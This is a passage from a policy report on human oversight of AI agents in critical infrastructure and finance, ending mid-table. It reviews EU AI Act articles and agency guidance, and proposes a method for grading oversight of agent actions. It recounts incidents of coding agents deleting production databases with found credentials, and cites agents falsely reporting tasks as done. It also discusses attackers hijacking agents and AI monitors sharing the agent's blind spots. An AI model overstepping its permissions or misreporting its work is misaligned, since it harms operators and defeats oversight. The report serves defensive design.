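Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, monitor the system in use, and support the provider's monitoring after sale. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. A grid agent's log could therefore omit what an engineer saw when approving a command, unless the provider decides that traceability requires it.

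Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which here means the infrastructure company. Its main duties are to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the company controls it
- monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk, and inform the provider and the authorities
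- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

An engineer who needs her manager's permission to stop the agent arguably lacks "authority" under the Act, even if the stop button works. The Act does not specify how many overseers a company needs or how many systems one person may oversee.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, but exempts the critical infrastructure systems listed in Annex III. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of provider or deployer duties, with lower caps for small companies.

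### Dates and technical standards

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The National Law Review gives the new date for Annex III systems, including those in critical infrastructure, as 2 December 2027. Systems embedded in regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, companies can use Article 14 to prepare, but regulators cannot enforce it against an AI agent used in a power grid.

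Technical standards could make the articles more precise. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Companies that follow the standard will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers, but only if the bodies adopt it and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

The international bodies ISO and IEC have a separate project, ISO/IEC 42105, for guidance on human oversight of AI systems. Such guidance makes recommendations instead of setting requirements, so it would not give an auditor mandatory clauses to check. EU law does not attach a presumption of conformity to it either.

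### What the cyber agencies recommend

The two joint guidance documents from national cyber agencies address infrastructure more directly, but both are voluntary. The December 2025 principles from CISA and its partners contain an explicit disclaimer that they impose no requirements, and the May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners consists of recommendations.

CISA distinguishes passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control. A company can put a passive system's recommendations through its existing change-management process, so that an engineer reviews them as she would a colleague's proposal. CISA advises caution with active systems because a problem can escalate before staff notice it. If the AI updates control logic, the company should add points where a person intervenes, based on safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors,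 or changes in the state of the equipment.

CISA recommends training staff to validate AI output with alternative sensors, and to know what to do if the output is invalid. For example, if the distributor's agent recommends a lower voltage because one substation meter reads high, an engineer can check a second meter. The second reading is especially useful because it does not depend on the agent.

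CISA recommends that any AI-enabled process be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. It advises companies to set thresholds for that switch, for example when the AI's outputs fall below safety or performance limits. It also advises them to add the AI's new ways of failing, and instructions for bypassing it, to their existing safety and incident procedures. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills people need for manual operation.

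CISA sets no numerical thresholds for human oversight. Its worked example on maintaining an industrial generator does set numerical targets for the benefits, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and caps the AI's data traffic at 80% of network bandwidth. But the requirement closest to human oversight is that false alarms should be "rare", which the example does not quantify. A company that copied it would have no agreed way to tell whether the alarms were wearing out its staff.

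ASD's ACSC writes mainly about office IT and is stricter about which tasks agents should do. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this advice rules out the distributor's switching job, with or without approval.

The guidance nevertheless recommends that agents get human approval before taking high-impact actions. Its examples of actions for human review are system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. These controls are partly a backstop to prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself. The guidance also recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

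Guidance from ASD's ACSC is unusually clear that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary. This avoids the problem with level 4 agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which have to recognise for themselves which actions need approval. The guidance also recommends that agents be unable to change their own privileges and that organisations test whether an agent can get around human approval.

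Another of its recommendations is that agents should, by default, stop and escalate to a human reviewer in uncertain scenarios. This may conflict with that rule, because if the agent has to recognise its own uncertainty, it partly decides whether a human gets involved. A company could avoid this by defining uncertainty through signals from outside the agent, such as two meters that disagree by more than a set amount.

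Stopping may also be the wrong default for physical equipment. An agent that stops partway through a switching sequence can leave the network weaker than before, whereas an IT agent that stops halfway through sorting files does little harm. CISA's advice to revert to conventional automation or manual operation fits OT better because it keeps the service running.

### Finance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published its final practices for AI on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and that more intensive oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. According to Infocom, a Greek technology outlet, the intensity of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is,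 and on the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability.

The June draft included a more concrete example, human approval for financial transactions above certain thresholds, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). A bank could test such a rule in an afternoon by having its agent attempt a payment just above the limit. However, the bank still chooses the threshold, and a limit per transaction would not stop an agent from splitting a large payment into many small ones.

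The FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms might treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final text, it warns instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. It adds that their actions and capabilities can change when they gain new tools or prompts, as PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports. The change is sensible because a manager can usually assume that a clerk who handled last month's payments well will do so this month, whereas an agent with a new tool may behave quite differently.

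The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) sound practices for AI do not bind banks by themselves. The consultation version of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) carries a notice that the FSB's activities create no legal rights or obligations, and the FSB's *Presentation on the FSB Sound Practices for AI Consultation Report* (2026) states that the practices are not intended as an international standard. National supervisors can still draw on the practices when they question a bank, so they may have more influence than their legal status suggests.

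### California's failed bills

California's SB 833, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have required human approval at state agencies that run critical infrastructure, but not at privately owned utilities. It did not become law. CalMatters' *SB 833* shows that the bill passed the Senate, but an Assembly committee held it on 13 August 2026, and the two-year session has since ended. The bill is also absent from McNerney's list of his signed bills in the California State Senate's *2026 Legislative and Budget Packages*.

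The bill's earliest version stated an intention to prohibit AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure. A later version required a person to review and approve every plan or action in advance, except where the resulting pause would destabilise an existing system. That version also required infrastructure bodies to report serious AI incidents, within four hours if the threat was urgent and continuing.

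The last version, which AGORA's *California SB 833* (2025) reproduces, dropped the incident reports and loosened the exception. A person would still have had to monitor the system in real time and approve any plan or action before the system carried it out. But if the agency's own oversight staff found prior approval "substantially disruptive to the operation of the covered AI system", the agency could have reviewed the system's actions periodically instead.

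This exception could have nullified the rule, because waiting for a person disrupts almost any fast automated system, and the test was disruption to the AI system, not to the water or power supply. The agency that wanted to use the system would also have made that finding itself. The basic duty covered "any plan or action", so it applied equally to trivial settings and dam gates. An agency would have had good practical reasons to use the exception for trivial settings, but nothing in the text would have stopped it from using the exception for dam gates too.

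McNerney's follow-up, SB 1011, was aimed at power and gas utilities. As introduced, it would have limited some uses of automated decision systems, required utilities to let qualified staff override them, and required human review and approval in certain circumstances, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026). McNerney had the bill moved to the inactive file on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026), and his list of signed bills does not include it. The list does include SB 947, which requires human oversight before AI can fire or discipline a worker.

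### Other frameworks, and rules that never mention AI

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and access beforehand, assign responsibility to named people, and require approval at checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions. It also recommends checking whether human oversight remains effective over time, which most of the other documents leave out.

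In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is also voluntary. The outcomes it lists for an organisation include defining, assessing and documenting its processes for human oversight, and having a way to deactivate a system that departs from its intended use. NIST started a standards initiative specifically for AI agents in February 2026, but it has not yet produced anything for a control room to comply with.

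Energy regulators have mostly asked for information so far. New York's order requires utilities to report their AI use, but this requirement does not set an oversight level. The NRC's notional autonomy levels impose no duties on nuclear plants.

Older rules may constrain agents more tightly. The NRC has long allowed only licensed staff to manipulate a reactor's controls. US reliability standards for the high-voltage grid require certified people in the control-room positions that perform reliability tasks. Neither rule was written for AI agents, and a company would need legal advice on how they apply to an agent's commands. But inspectors don't have to wait until 2027 to check a licence or a certificate.

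### Sorting the demands

These requirements fall into three kinds, depending on how an inspector could check them. Some can be tested by running a trial to see whether the system or person does what the text requires. Others can only be documented, because the text requires a record, an appointment or a training course without specifying what it must achieve. A third kind needs judgement, because it depends on words such as "appropriate" or "high-risk" that reasonable inspectors could apply differently.

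The table groups the demands by our interpretation of their current wording. A company can move some of them into the first group by adding a number or a list. Most of the testable demands concern machinery, such as stop functions and logs. Demands about the overseer's understanding and attention are mostly in the other two groups, although understanding and attention largely determine whether the overseer will use the stop button in time. The AI Act entries apply only to high-risk systems, and only from the dates above.

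| Demand | Source | Kind | What an inspector could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer can interpret the output correctly | AI Act, Article 14(4)(c) | Can be tested | Show engineers outputs with known meanings |
| Overseer can disregard, override or reverse an output | AI Act, Article 14(4)(d) | Can be tested | Have an engineer refuse and reverse sample actions |
| Overseer can halt the system in a safe state | AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Can be tested | Stop it mid-task and compare the result with the declared safe state |
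| System records events automatically | AI Act, Article 12 | Can be tested | Trigger known events and look for them in the log |
| Deployer keeps logs for at least six months | AI Act, Article 26 | Can be tested | Request entries from a date five months ago |
| AI-enabled process can revert to conventional or manual operation | CISA | Can be tested | Switch off the AI in a drill |
| Agent cannot take high-impact actions without approval | ASD’s ACSC | Can be tested, once the company lists the actions | Have the agent attempt a listed action |
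| Overseer remains aware of automation bias | AI Act, Article 14(4)(b) | Can only be documented | Read the training records |
| Deployer assigns trained overseers with authority | AI Act, Article 26 | Can only be documented | Read appointments, training records and stop procedures |
| People, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary | ASD’s ACSC | Can only be documented | See who wrote and approved the list of actions |
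| Firm sets risk-based triggers for approval | FSB, as reported by CNA | Can only be documented | Read the triggers and the reasons for them |
| AI is a safety component | AI Act, Annex III | Needs judgement | Weigh the intended purpose against the protective function |
| Overseer properly understands capacities and limitations | AI Act, Article 14(4)(a) | Needs judgement | Question engineers, without an agreed threshold |
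| Oversight matches risk, autonomy and context | AI Act, Article 14(3) | Needs judgement | Review the company's reasoning |
| Company limits AI's active control without a human in the loop | CISA | Needs judgement | Ask how much unattended control remains and why |
| Organisation uses agents only for low-risk tasks | ASD’s ACSC | Needs judgement | Review how it rated each task |
| Prior approval would be "substantially disruptive" | SB 833, not enacted | Needs judgement | Compare the delay with the harm that approval could prevent |

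## Choosing a level for each kind of action

Under official guidance, infrastructure companies should classify an agent's actions, but the guidance doesn't specify a method. A workable method has four steps: list every action the agent's permissions allow, group similar actions into classes, rate each class, and assign it an oversight level. No regulator has published the whole procedure, which combines advice from ASD's ACSC on impact and reversibility with Sharma and Pursiainen's response-time criterion and adds an order for applying these criteria.

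### Listing what the permissions allow

The list should include everything the agent's accounts allow it to do, because its job description covers only what the company wants it to do. The fictional distributor gave its agent four jobs, but the account that lets the agent reorder maintenance tickets might also let it close or delete them, and the account for voltage set points might also let it send commands to other equipment in the same substation.

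An administrator can compile the list by exporting the rights of each account the agent uses and testing any unclear ones on a copy of the system. The administrator should also search the agent's working files for stray passwords and access tokens (which programs use like passwords), because the agent can use any it can read. If the agent has a tool that runs arbitrary commands, the list would be endless, so the company first has to replace that tool with a fixed set of commands.

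The search matters because, as Reavis pointed out, a written policy can't hold back an agent whose credentials allow more than the policy does. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, learned this in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported that Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had taken nine seconds to delete the company's live database and the backups stored with it, using a single command to the hosting provider.

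According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where companies test changes before they go live. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* adds that the agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used a token it had found, and the company had not realised the token allowed this. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports the chief executive's claim that the agent could run deletion commands without asking for confirmation.

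Crane also writes that the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed the safety rules it had broken. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, which is why The Verge advises caution. Whatever the agent's reasons, the token allowed the deletion and nobody had to approve it, so the agent had the freedom of the limits level without any enforced limits. The extent of the damage is less clear. Crane describes a 30-hour timeline, while the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, gives a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The Verge reports that the data was eventually recovered.

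A second case, at Amazon, is disputed. The Decoder summarises a Financial Times report in which four people described a 13-hour interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon says the event was extremely limited and affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It also says the Financial Times's claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

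However, the two sides agree about the permissions. In a reposted copy of the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, employees say that the AI tools received the same permissions as the engineers who used them. The engineers made the changes without the second person's approval that they would normally need. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer in the December incident had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is a sensible fix whether one blames the engineer or the tool.

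Neither company ran a power grid, and two incidents don't show how often such failures occur. But a control system also checks which account sent a command, so the same mistake is possible there.

An agent can also do damage through its permissions without malfunctioning. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. When someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

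Once the list is complete, the company should remove every permission that the agent's jobs don't require and have the control system check the remaining permissions at each action. ASD's ACSC warns about systems that check permissions only at startup. If voltage changes moved from supervision to approval because of a storm, an agent in such a system would keep making them under supervision.

### Grouping and rating the actions

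An action class is a group of actions similar enough in consequence, reversibility and speed to share one level. Each class takes the rating of its most dangerous action, so an action that is much more dangerous than the rest needs its own class. Two actions can belong in different classes even if they use the same command. For example, setting a substation's voltage within the range that engineers have approved belongs in a different class from setting it outside that range.

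The first rating is the worst credible consequence if the agent gets the action wrong and nobody steps in. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish errors of commission, where a system does the wrong thing, from errors of omission, where it fails to act when it should. The rating has to cover both. They also point out that failures in electricity and communications tend to spread to other infrastructure, so the distributor should count the telephone masts and water pumps that lose power as well as its own customers.

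ASD's ACSC also recommends rating likelihood, but there is good reason to leave it out at first. A company with a new agent has no track record from which to estimate likelihood, and a low guess is the easiest way to argue for a looser level. Without a likelihood rating, some actions that rarely go wrong will get a stricter level than they need until the company has collected enough evidence to relax it.

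The second rating is reversibility, meaning whether the company can restore the earlier state before the error does harm. PocketOS had backups that made a deletion reversible on paper, but they were on the volume that the agent deleted. An action counts as reversible only if the agent can't also destroy the means of reversing it.

The third rating is the time available, which is how long an error takes to do harm. The company compares it with the time a person needs to notice the error, decide what to do and act. Companies can easily confuse the time available with the harm caused by waiting, which is a separate matter. If the agent closes the wrong switch, it may injure someone at once, so the time available is practically zero. But the customers on that line have already lost supply, and five minutes of checking beforehand only makes their outage five minutes longer. A person therefore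 can't correct a switching error before it does harm, but does have time to check the proposal first.

### Turning ratings into a level

The company can then ask three questions about each class and stop at the first "yes":

1. Could the action weaken a safeguard on which another class depends? If so, remove the permission.
2. Could an error do serious harm before a person could notice and reverse it? If so, require approval. If nobody would have time to check the proposal either, take the action away from the agent or find a safeguard that works without a person.
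3. Could an error do serious harm that a person would have time to notice and prevent? If so, use supervision.

A class with three "no" answers can go to the limits level, with bounds that something outside the agent enforces.

If a class of actions calls for the approval level but the company can't show that its software reliably holds each command, the class drops to the advice level and the agent loses its write access.

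The company should define "serious" before anyone rates an action, because otherwise managers can adjust the threshold to get the levels they want. The distributor might count any injury as serious, or a loss of supply to more than 1,000 customers. When two people disagree about an answer, the company should use the stricter one, as in EASA's tie-break rule.

### The distributor's ratings

The ratings in this table are illustrative, and a real distributor would have to justify its own.

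| Action class | Worst consequence | Can the company undo an error? | Time available | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage notices from a fixed template | Customers get a confusing or mistaken notice | Mostly, with a correction | Hours | Limits |
| Order of maintenance tickets | A defective switch goes unrepaired and fails | Yes, until the equipment fails | Days to weeks | Supervision |
| Voltage set points inside the approved band | Voltage falls too low at the end of a long line | Yes, by restoring the earlier value | Tens of minutes | Supervision |
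| Switching sequences | A line becomes live while a crew is working on it | No | Practically none | Approval |
| Protection settings | A relay fails to disconnect the next fault | Only if someone finds the error first | Unknown | Prohibited |

Outage notices get the limits level only because the bounds remove the dangerous cases and leave errors that are mostly a nuisance. If the agent could write notices freely, it might tell customers that a fallen line was safe to touch, or give a false restoration time to someone who depends on medical equipment at home. So the template contains no safety advice, the restoration time comes from the outage system, and staff telephone the customers on the medical register. The messaging system also caps the number of notices per hour.

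A maintenance planner can supervise the ticket order by reviewing the changes every morning, without watching the queue all day. A bad order takes days to do harm, so the planner can still put a ticket back in time. The reviews need to be closer together than the time an error takes to do harm.

The agent's voltage settings need supervision even though the substation equipment rejects any value outside the voltage band. Engineers have to make the band wide enough for both a quiet summer night and a winter evening, so a value inside it can still be wrong for the hour. For example, a value near the bottom can be fine at three in the morning but too low at six in the evening, when demand is high and the voltage drops along the line. The supervising engineer watches for such values.

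Switching requires the operator's approval, with a separate confirmation for each step. This still assumes the operator has time to read each proposal when a storm creates a queue.

Protection settings determine how much current a relay allows, and for how long, before it disconnects a line. The agent may carry out switching steps with approval but may not change protection settings, although a mistake in either can kill someone. This is because a wrong setting has no visible effect until the next fault, which may be months away, so an engineer who approves one gets no early sign of her mistake. A wrong setting also weakens a safeguard that protects people if the agent makes other errors. Protection engineers change settings rarely, after careful study, so the distributor loses little by not letting the agent change them.

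The same reasoning applies to the voltage band, the stop function, the logs and the agent's own permissions. ASD's ACSC recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete audit records before it goes ahead.

### Small actions that add up

A level applies to one action at a time, but an agent can do serious harm through many small actions that each comply with the rules. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings on her behalf. Each refusal is reasonable on its own, for example because the slot is already full. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would object to this pattern at once, but she couldn't detect it from any single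 refusal.

The same problem can affect the distributor's tickets. If a rule says that no ticket may fall more than five places in a night, the agent can still move a ticket down 150 places over 30 nights without breaking the rule. The planner, who sees only small changes each morning, might well approve all of them.

A better rule limits the outcome. No ticket may pass its inspection deadline without the planner's consent, whatever caused the delay. For voltage, the distributor could cap the total change at each substation per day and the number of substations the agent may change within an hour. For payments, a bank could cap the daily total to each recipient, which would catch an agent that splits a large payment into many small ones.

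These caps work only for totals that somebody thought to count, and nobody would have thought to count student meetings before the pattern appeared. So the company also needs to review the agent's record over weeks or months to see who or what has consistently fared worse. For tickets, the planner could compare how long repairs waited in each district before and after the agent took over. Such a review finds harm only after it has begun, so it can't replace the caps.

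Actions from different classes can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose the engineer checks the ticket system to see whether a crew is working on a line before she approves a switching step. If the agent can mark tickets as complete, it can alter the evidence she uses to check its proposal. Each class looks acceptable on its own, because a planner supervises the ticket changes and the engineer approves the switching, but together they could kill someone. After rating the classes separately, the company should check whether any of them lets the agent change information that an overseer uses in another. If one does, the company should remove that permission or give the overseer a separate source, such as a telephone call to the crew.

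### Tasks handed to other agents

Some agents can create sub-agents and pass parts of a task to them. ASD's ACSC warns that the people in charge can't always see these chains of delegation. A company might carefully assign an oversight level to the first agent and then find that a third agent, which nobody had rated, took the action.

ASD's ACSC gives a hypothetical example of how trust between agents spreads the damage. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted account. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone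 with few rights gets a more privileged program to act for them.

The most reliable defence is to attach the level to the action and enforce it where the command enters the control system. If the distributor's gateway holds every switching command until an engineer approves it, the same check applies no matter which agent sent the command or how many others were involved. The gateway must also accept approval only from a person's account, because otherwise one agent could approve another's request.

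Permissions need similar treatment. ASD's ACSC recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and forbidding unapproved delegation unless it has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. Without an expiry time, a sub-agent created during a storm might still have access to the substations months later. A company could also require that a sub-agent never get more access than the agent that created it.

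A gateway can't stop false information, though. The distributor's agent might ask a sub-agent whether a line is isolated, receive a made-up "yes", and present it to the engineer as fact, all before any command reaches the gateway. ASD's ACSC describes the same failure, in which later agents accept an earlier one's invented output as true. So the engineer's screen should show switch positions directly from the equipment, next to the agents' conclusions.

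### Actions too fast or too numerous for a person

Approval and supervision both work only if a person can keep up. Some actions cause harm within milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to intervene. Others are slow enough individually but come by the thousand. A company can sometimes avoid the problem by having the agent do less, such as adjusting voltages every half hour instead of every minute. Where it can't, there are three main proposals, each open to the objection that it is no longer human oversight.

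#### Conventional automation and independent safety functions

The oldest approach is to keep the agent out of fast decisions. A protective relay, for example, disconnects a short-circuited line in a fraction of a second. Engineers know from long experience how relays fail and can test one against its specification. A language model adds nothing useful to this task and may respond differently to the same input on different days.

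A less strict version lets the AI act quickly but adds safety functions that contain no AI. A safety function is a device or program whose only job is to prevent a particular hazard. For example, an interlock blocks a command to close a switch onto an earthed line. Sharma and Pursiainen require such safeguards for their out-of-the-loop mode.

They cite two international documents on this. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) deals with AI in safety-related functions, including the use of non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls. ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) deals with controllability: whether people can observe the system's state, how control passes from the system to a person, how the system reacts to uncertainty, and how to verify all this. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, which informs but sets no requirements, so a company can't claim to have passed it.

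The strongest argument for this approach is that it doesn't depend on the agent. Substation equipment that rejects any voltage outside the band does so whether the agent is mistaken, compromised or working well. But this holds only if the safeguard is independent. If the agent can change the band, or if the agent and the safeguard rely on the same faulty sensor, one failure can defeat both. An inspector can test the first condition by sending an out-of-band command from the agent's own account.

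Safety functions also cover only the hazards that engineers foresaw. An interlock can detect whether a line is earthed, but not whether a crew has gone to the wrong pole. This is one reason switching still needs an engineer.

The objection that automatic safeguards aren't human oversight is largely correct. In Manheim and Homewood's terms they are control, and they become oversight only if someone regularly reviews how often they intervene and whether their settings still fit the network. For actions that take milliseconds, they are still a better choice than having a person watch, because a person can't react in time.

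#### Limits set beforehand

Baum and colleagues offer the most developed defence of limits as a form of human oversight. They argue that approving each of an agent's actions destroys the benefit of having an agent, while reviewing overall patterns happens too late to prevent some harms. They therefore develop the anticipatory oversight that Baum and Laux described, intending it to supplement live intervention.

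The person in charge writes what they call a normative agenda, with four kinds of content. For the distributor's ticket queue it might look like this:

- Purposes: repair the equipment most likely to fail first, and keep travel time down.
- Authorisation boundaries: reorder tickets, but never close or delete them.
- Considerations: rural customers should not wait longer just because they live far from the depot.
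- Escalation triggers: ask the planner if a ticket is within a week of its deadline, or if two inspection reports disagree.

The agent works within this agenda. People then read the agent's record and revise the agenda to cover what it missed. The planner in this example might add the line about rural customers only after noticing that those customers had waited longer.

Baum and colleagues set three conditions for the technical system. It must be able to express the agenda as reasons with exceptions, not just as a flat list of rules. People must be able to compare the agent's record with the agenda, so a record with more justifications than anyone has time to read would fail this condition. Revisions must take effect reliably and soon enough to matter.

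Baum and colleagues argue that this is still human oversight, because people continue to influence what the agent does through the conditions under which it acts. They also argue that it is compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act. However, in *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

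Baum and colleagues also worry that a company could write agendas, hold reviews and file the results without changing anything the agent does. They admit that their framework can't prevent this illusion of control, but they think it makes the illusion easier to detect. They also say that a company should postpone a high-risk deployment if the system can't meet the three conditions, and that the record of deployed agents suggests current systems don't meet them.

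Baum and colleagues make a philosophical argument and report no trial. They deliberately limit the argument to a single person supervising one or more agents, and leave out cases where an institution is in charge or several agents negotiate with each other. An infrastructure company is an institution whose planners, engineers and managers may each want different things from the agent, so applying the framework here goes beyond what Baum and colleagues claim.

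The four kinds of content also differ in how well a company can enforce them. Software outside the agent can block a forbidden action or call the planner when a deadline approaches. It can't easily make the agent give proper weight to rural customers, because that depends on how the model interprets the instruction. When the distributor assigns a level, it should count only the boundaries and triggers that work even if the agent ignores its instructions. The purposes and considerations are worth writing down, but they are closer to guidance than to a safety measure.

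Triggers also work only if somebody answers them in time. If an engineer needs five minutes to respond to the agent's call for help, the system must be able to wait safely for five minutes. For actions that do harm within milliseconds, no trigger will bring a person in soon enough, so the company must rely on independent safety functions.

#### AI systems that watch other AI systems

The third proposal is to have AI monitor the agent and alert a person when something looks wrong. An opinion article on Mondaq argues that people can no longer oversee the most advanced agents directly, because the agents are too fast and opaque, handle too much data, and deal with unknown outside systems that are often agents themselves. The article compares AI monitors to safety systems in factories and security software on laptops, which turn events that people couldn't follow into warnings they can act on.

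This is a fair description of the problem, but the evidence for the solution is thin. The article reports encouraging first-hand results with language models that judge other models' output, but gives no figures. It also estimates that the control tools are at least a year from being adequate.

ASD's ACSC recommends several uses of AI monitors but is more careful about what they may replace. A second agent can check each new task against company policy before the first agent starts it. Actions with moderate stakes can require agreement from several agents, and actions with high stakes must also have a person's approval. Independent monitors should also compare an agent's reports with the system logs. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which some deployed agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed that they had not.

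The main technical worry is that the monitor and the agent may make the same mistakes. Suppose the agent gets 100 out of 10,000 actions wrong. A monitor that misses one fault in ten would let 10 through. But a monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may accept the same bad reasoning and miss six in ten, which would let 60 through. A company that had tested this monitor only on faults from other sources would still expect 10. An attacker can make the problem worse, because text that misleads the agent may also mislead a similar monitor. ASD's ACSC warns that a single compromised agent can exploit the trust between agents and the procedures they use to reach agreement.

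Whether the monitor provides human oversight depends on what happens after it finds a problem. If it blocks the action by itself, it is another automatic control, and a less predictable one than an interlock. If it alerts an engineer who has the time and the means to intervene, the engineer oversees the actions it flags. Nobody oversees the other actions, because the engineer sees only what the monitor flags and cannot notice what it misses.

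Using a language model to judge whether an action looks unusual also partly conflicts with the principle that people, not the AI, decide when an action needs approval, even if the model is separate from the agent. A monitor that applies a fixed list written by engineers is consistent with that principle. If it uses a language model, the company can reduce the problem by having staff regularly examine a random sample of the actions the model let through, which would at least give an estimate of how many faults it misses.

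For now, an infrastructure company should choose each level as if the AI monitor were switched off. The distributor could reasonably add a monitor that warns the engineer about odd switching proposals, and it might catch errors she would miss at four in the morning. But the monitor would not justify moving switching from approval to supervision, because a wrong step would still hurt someone before she could respond to the alert.

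## Writing a level as a requirement that can be failed

The distributor's ratings put switching sequences at the approval level. Under that label alone, the company has to provide little more than an approve button. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the company justifies it afterwards. A requirement is therefore useful only if it states in advance what would count as failing it.

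### The parts of a clause

A testable clause has ten parts:

- the action class, defined so that software can recognise it
- the responsible person, by post and qualification
- the information that person sees when deciding
- the power to refuse or stop, and whose permission it needs (ideally nobody's)
- a time limit, and what happens when it runs out
- a pass mark
- a test method
- how often the company repeats the test
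- the evidence it keeps
- what happens if it fails.

Article 14 of the AI Act deals with the overseer's information and powers, but has no time limit, pass mark or test.

Showing the overseer more information doesn't always help. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, correct or not. The clause should therefore list readings that don't come from the agent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Doing this for a whole switching sequence would take too long, but an engineer could mark where she thinks the fault is before the agent's proposal appears.

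The clause should also name a second person. Baum and Laux argue that someone who has to approve each action is partly running the process, and may lose the critical distance that oversight needs. They suggest that a structurally independent person review the overall pattern. For the distributor, this could be a safety manager who doesn't supervise the shift.

### Two vague demands, rewritten

Article 14's halt in a safe state and the human approval that ASD's ACSC recommends for high-impact actions are two official demands that show what the missing parts add. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) summarises high-impact actions as those where mistakes would be costly, which still gives an inspector no threshold.

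*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) turns Article 14 into a much more precise rule for an agent that issues purchase orders. Any order of €50,000 or more waits for a named group of managers, who have 600 seconds to approve, change or refuse it. If nobody answers, the software refuses the order. If a manager changes the order, the software checks it again. The amount is a field in the order, so no AI model has to judge whether the order is important.

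Besanson also simulated a purchasing task, and no action that broke a hard rule went through as long as the software evaluated the rules exactly. But the simulation had no human managers, so it can't show whether managers would notice a bad order. Besanson warns that such a system is not certified as legal, because a company can perfectly enforce a mistaken reading of the law.

The table adds the missing parts and applies the clause to a bank's payment agent. It also rewrites the stop requirement for the distributor's voltage set points, which are at the supervision level. The numbers are illustrative.

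| Part | Stopping the agent | Approving a high-impact action |
|---|---|---|
| Action class | Voltage changes inside the approved band | Payments that bring a recipient's total for the day to €50,000 or more |
| Responsible person | Control engineer on duty | Any one of five named payment managers |
| Information shown | Old and new set points, and meter readings from the end of each line | Original invoice, and account details from the supplier register |
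| Power | Stop all changes and restore earlier values without permission | Refuse or change the payment without permission |
| Time limit | 10 minutes from a bad change to restored values | 600 seconds, after which the software refuses the payment |
| Pass mark | Engineers succeed in all 20 drills, and each substation returns to the last value an engineer set | No payment in the class leaves without approval, and managers approve at most 1 of 30 faulty payments |
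| Test method | A tester makes bad changes on a simulator during an ordinary shift | A tester submits payments just below and at the threshold, splits a large one, and adds faulty ones |
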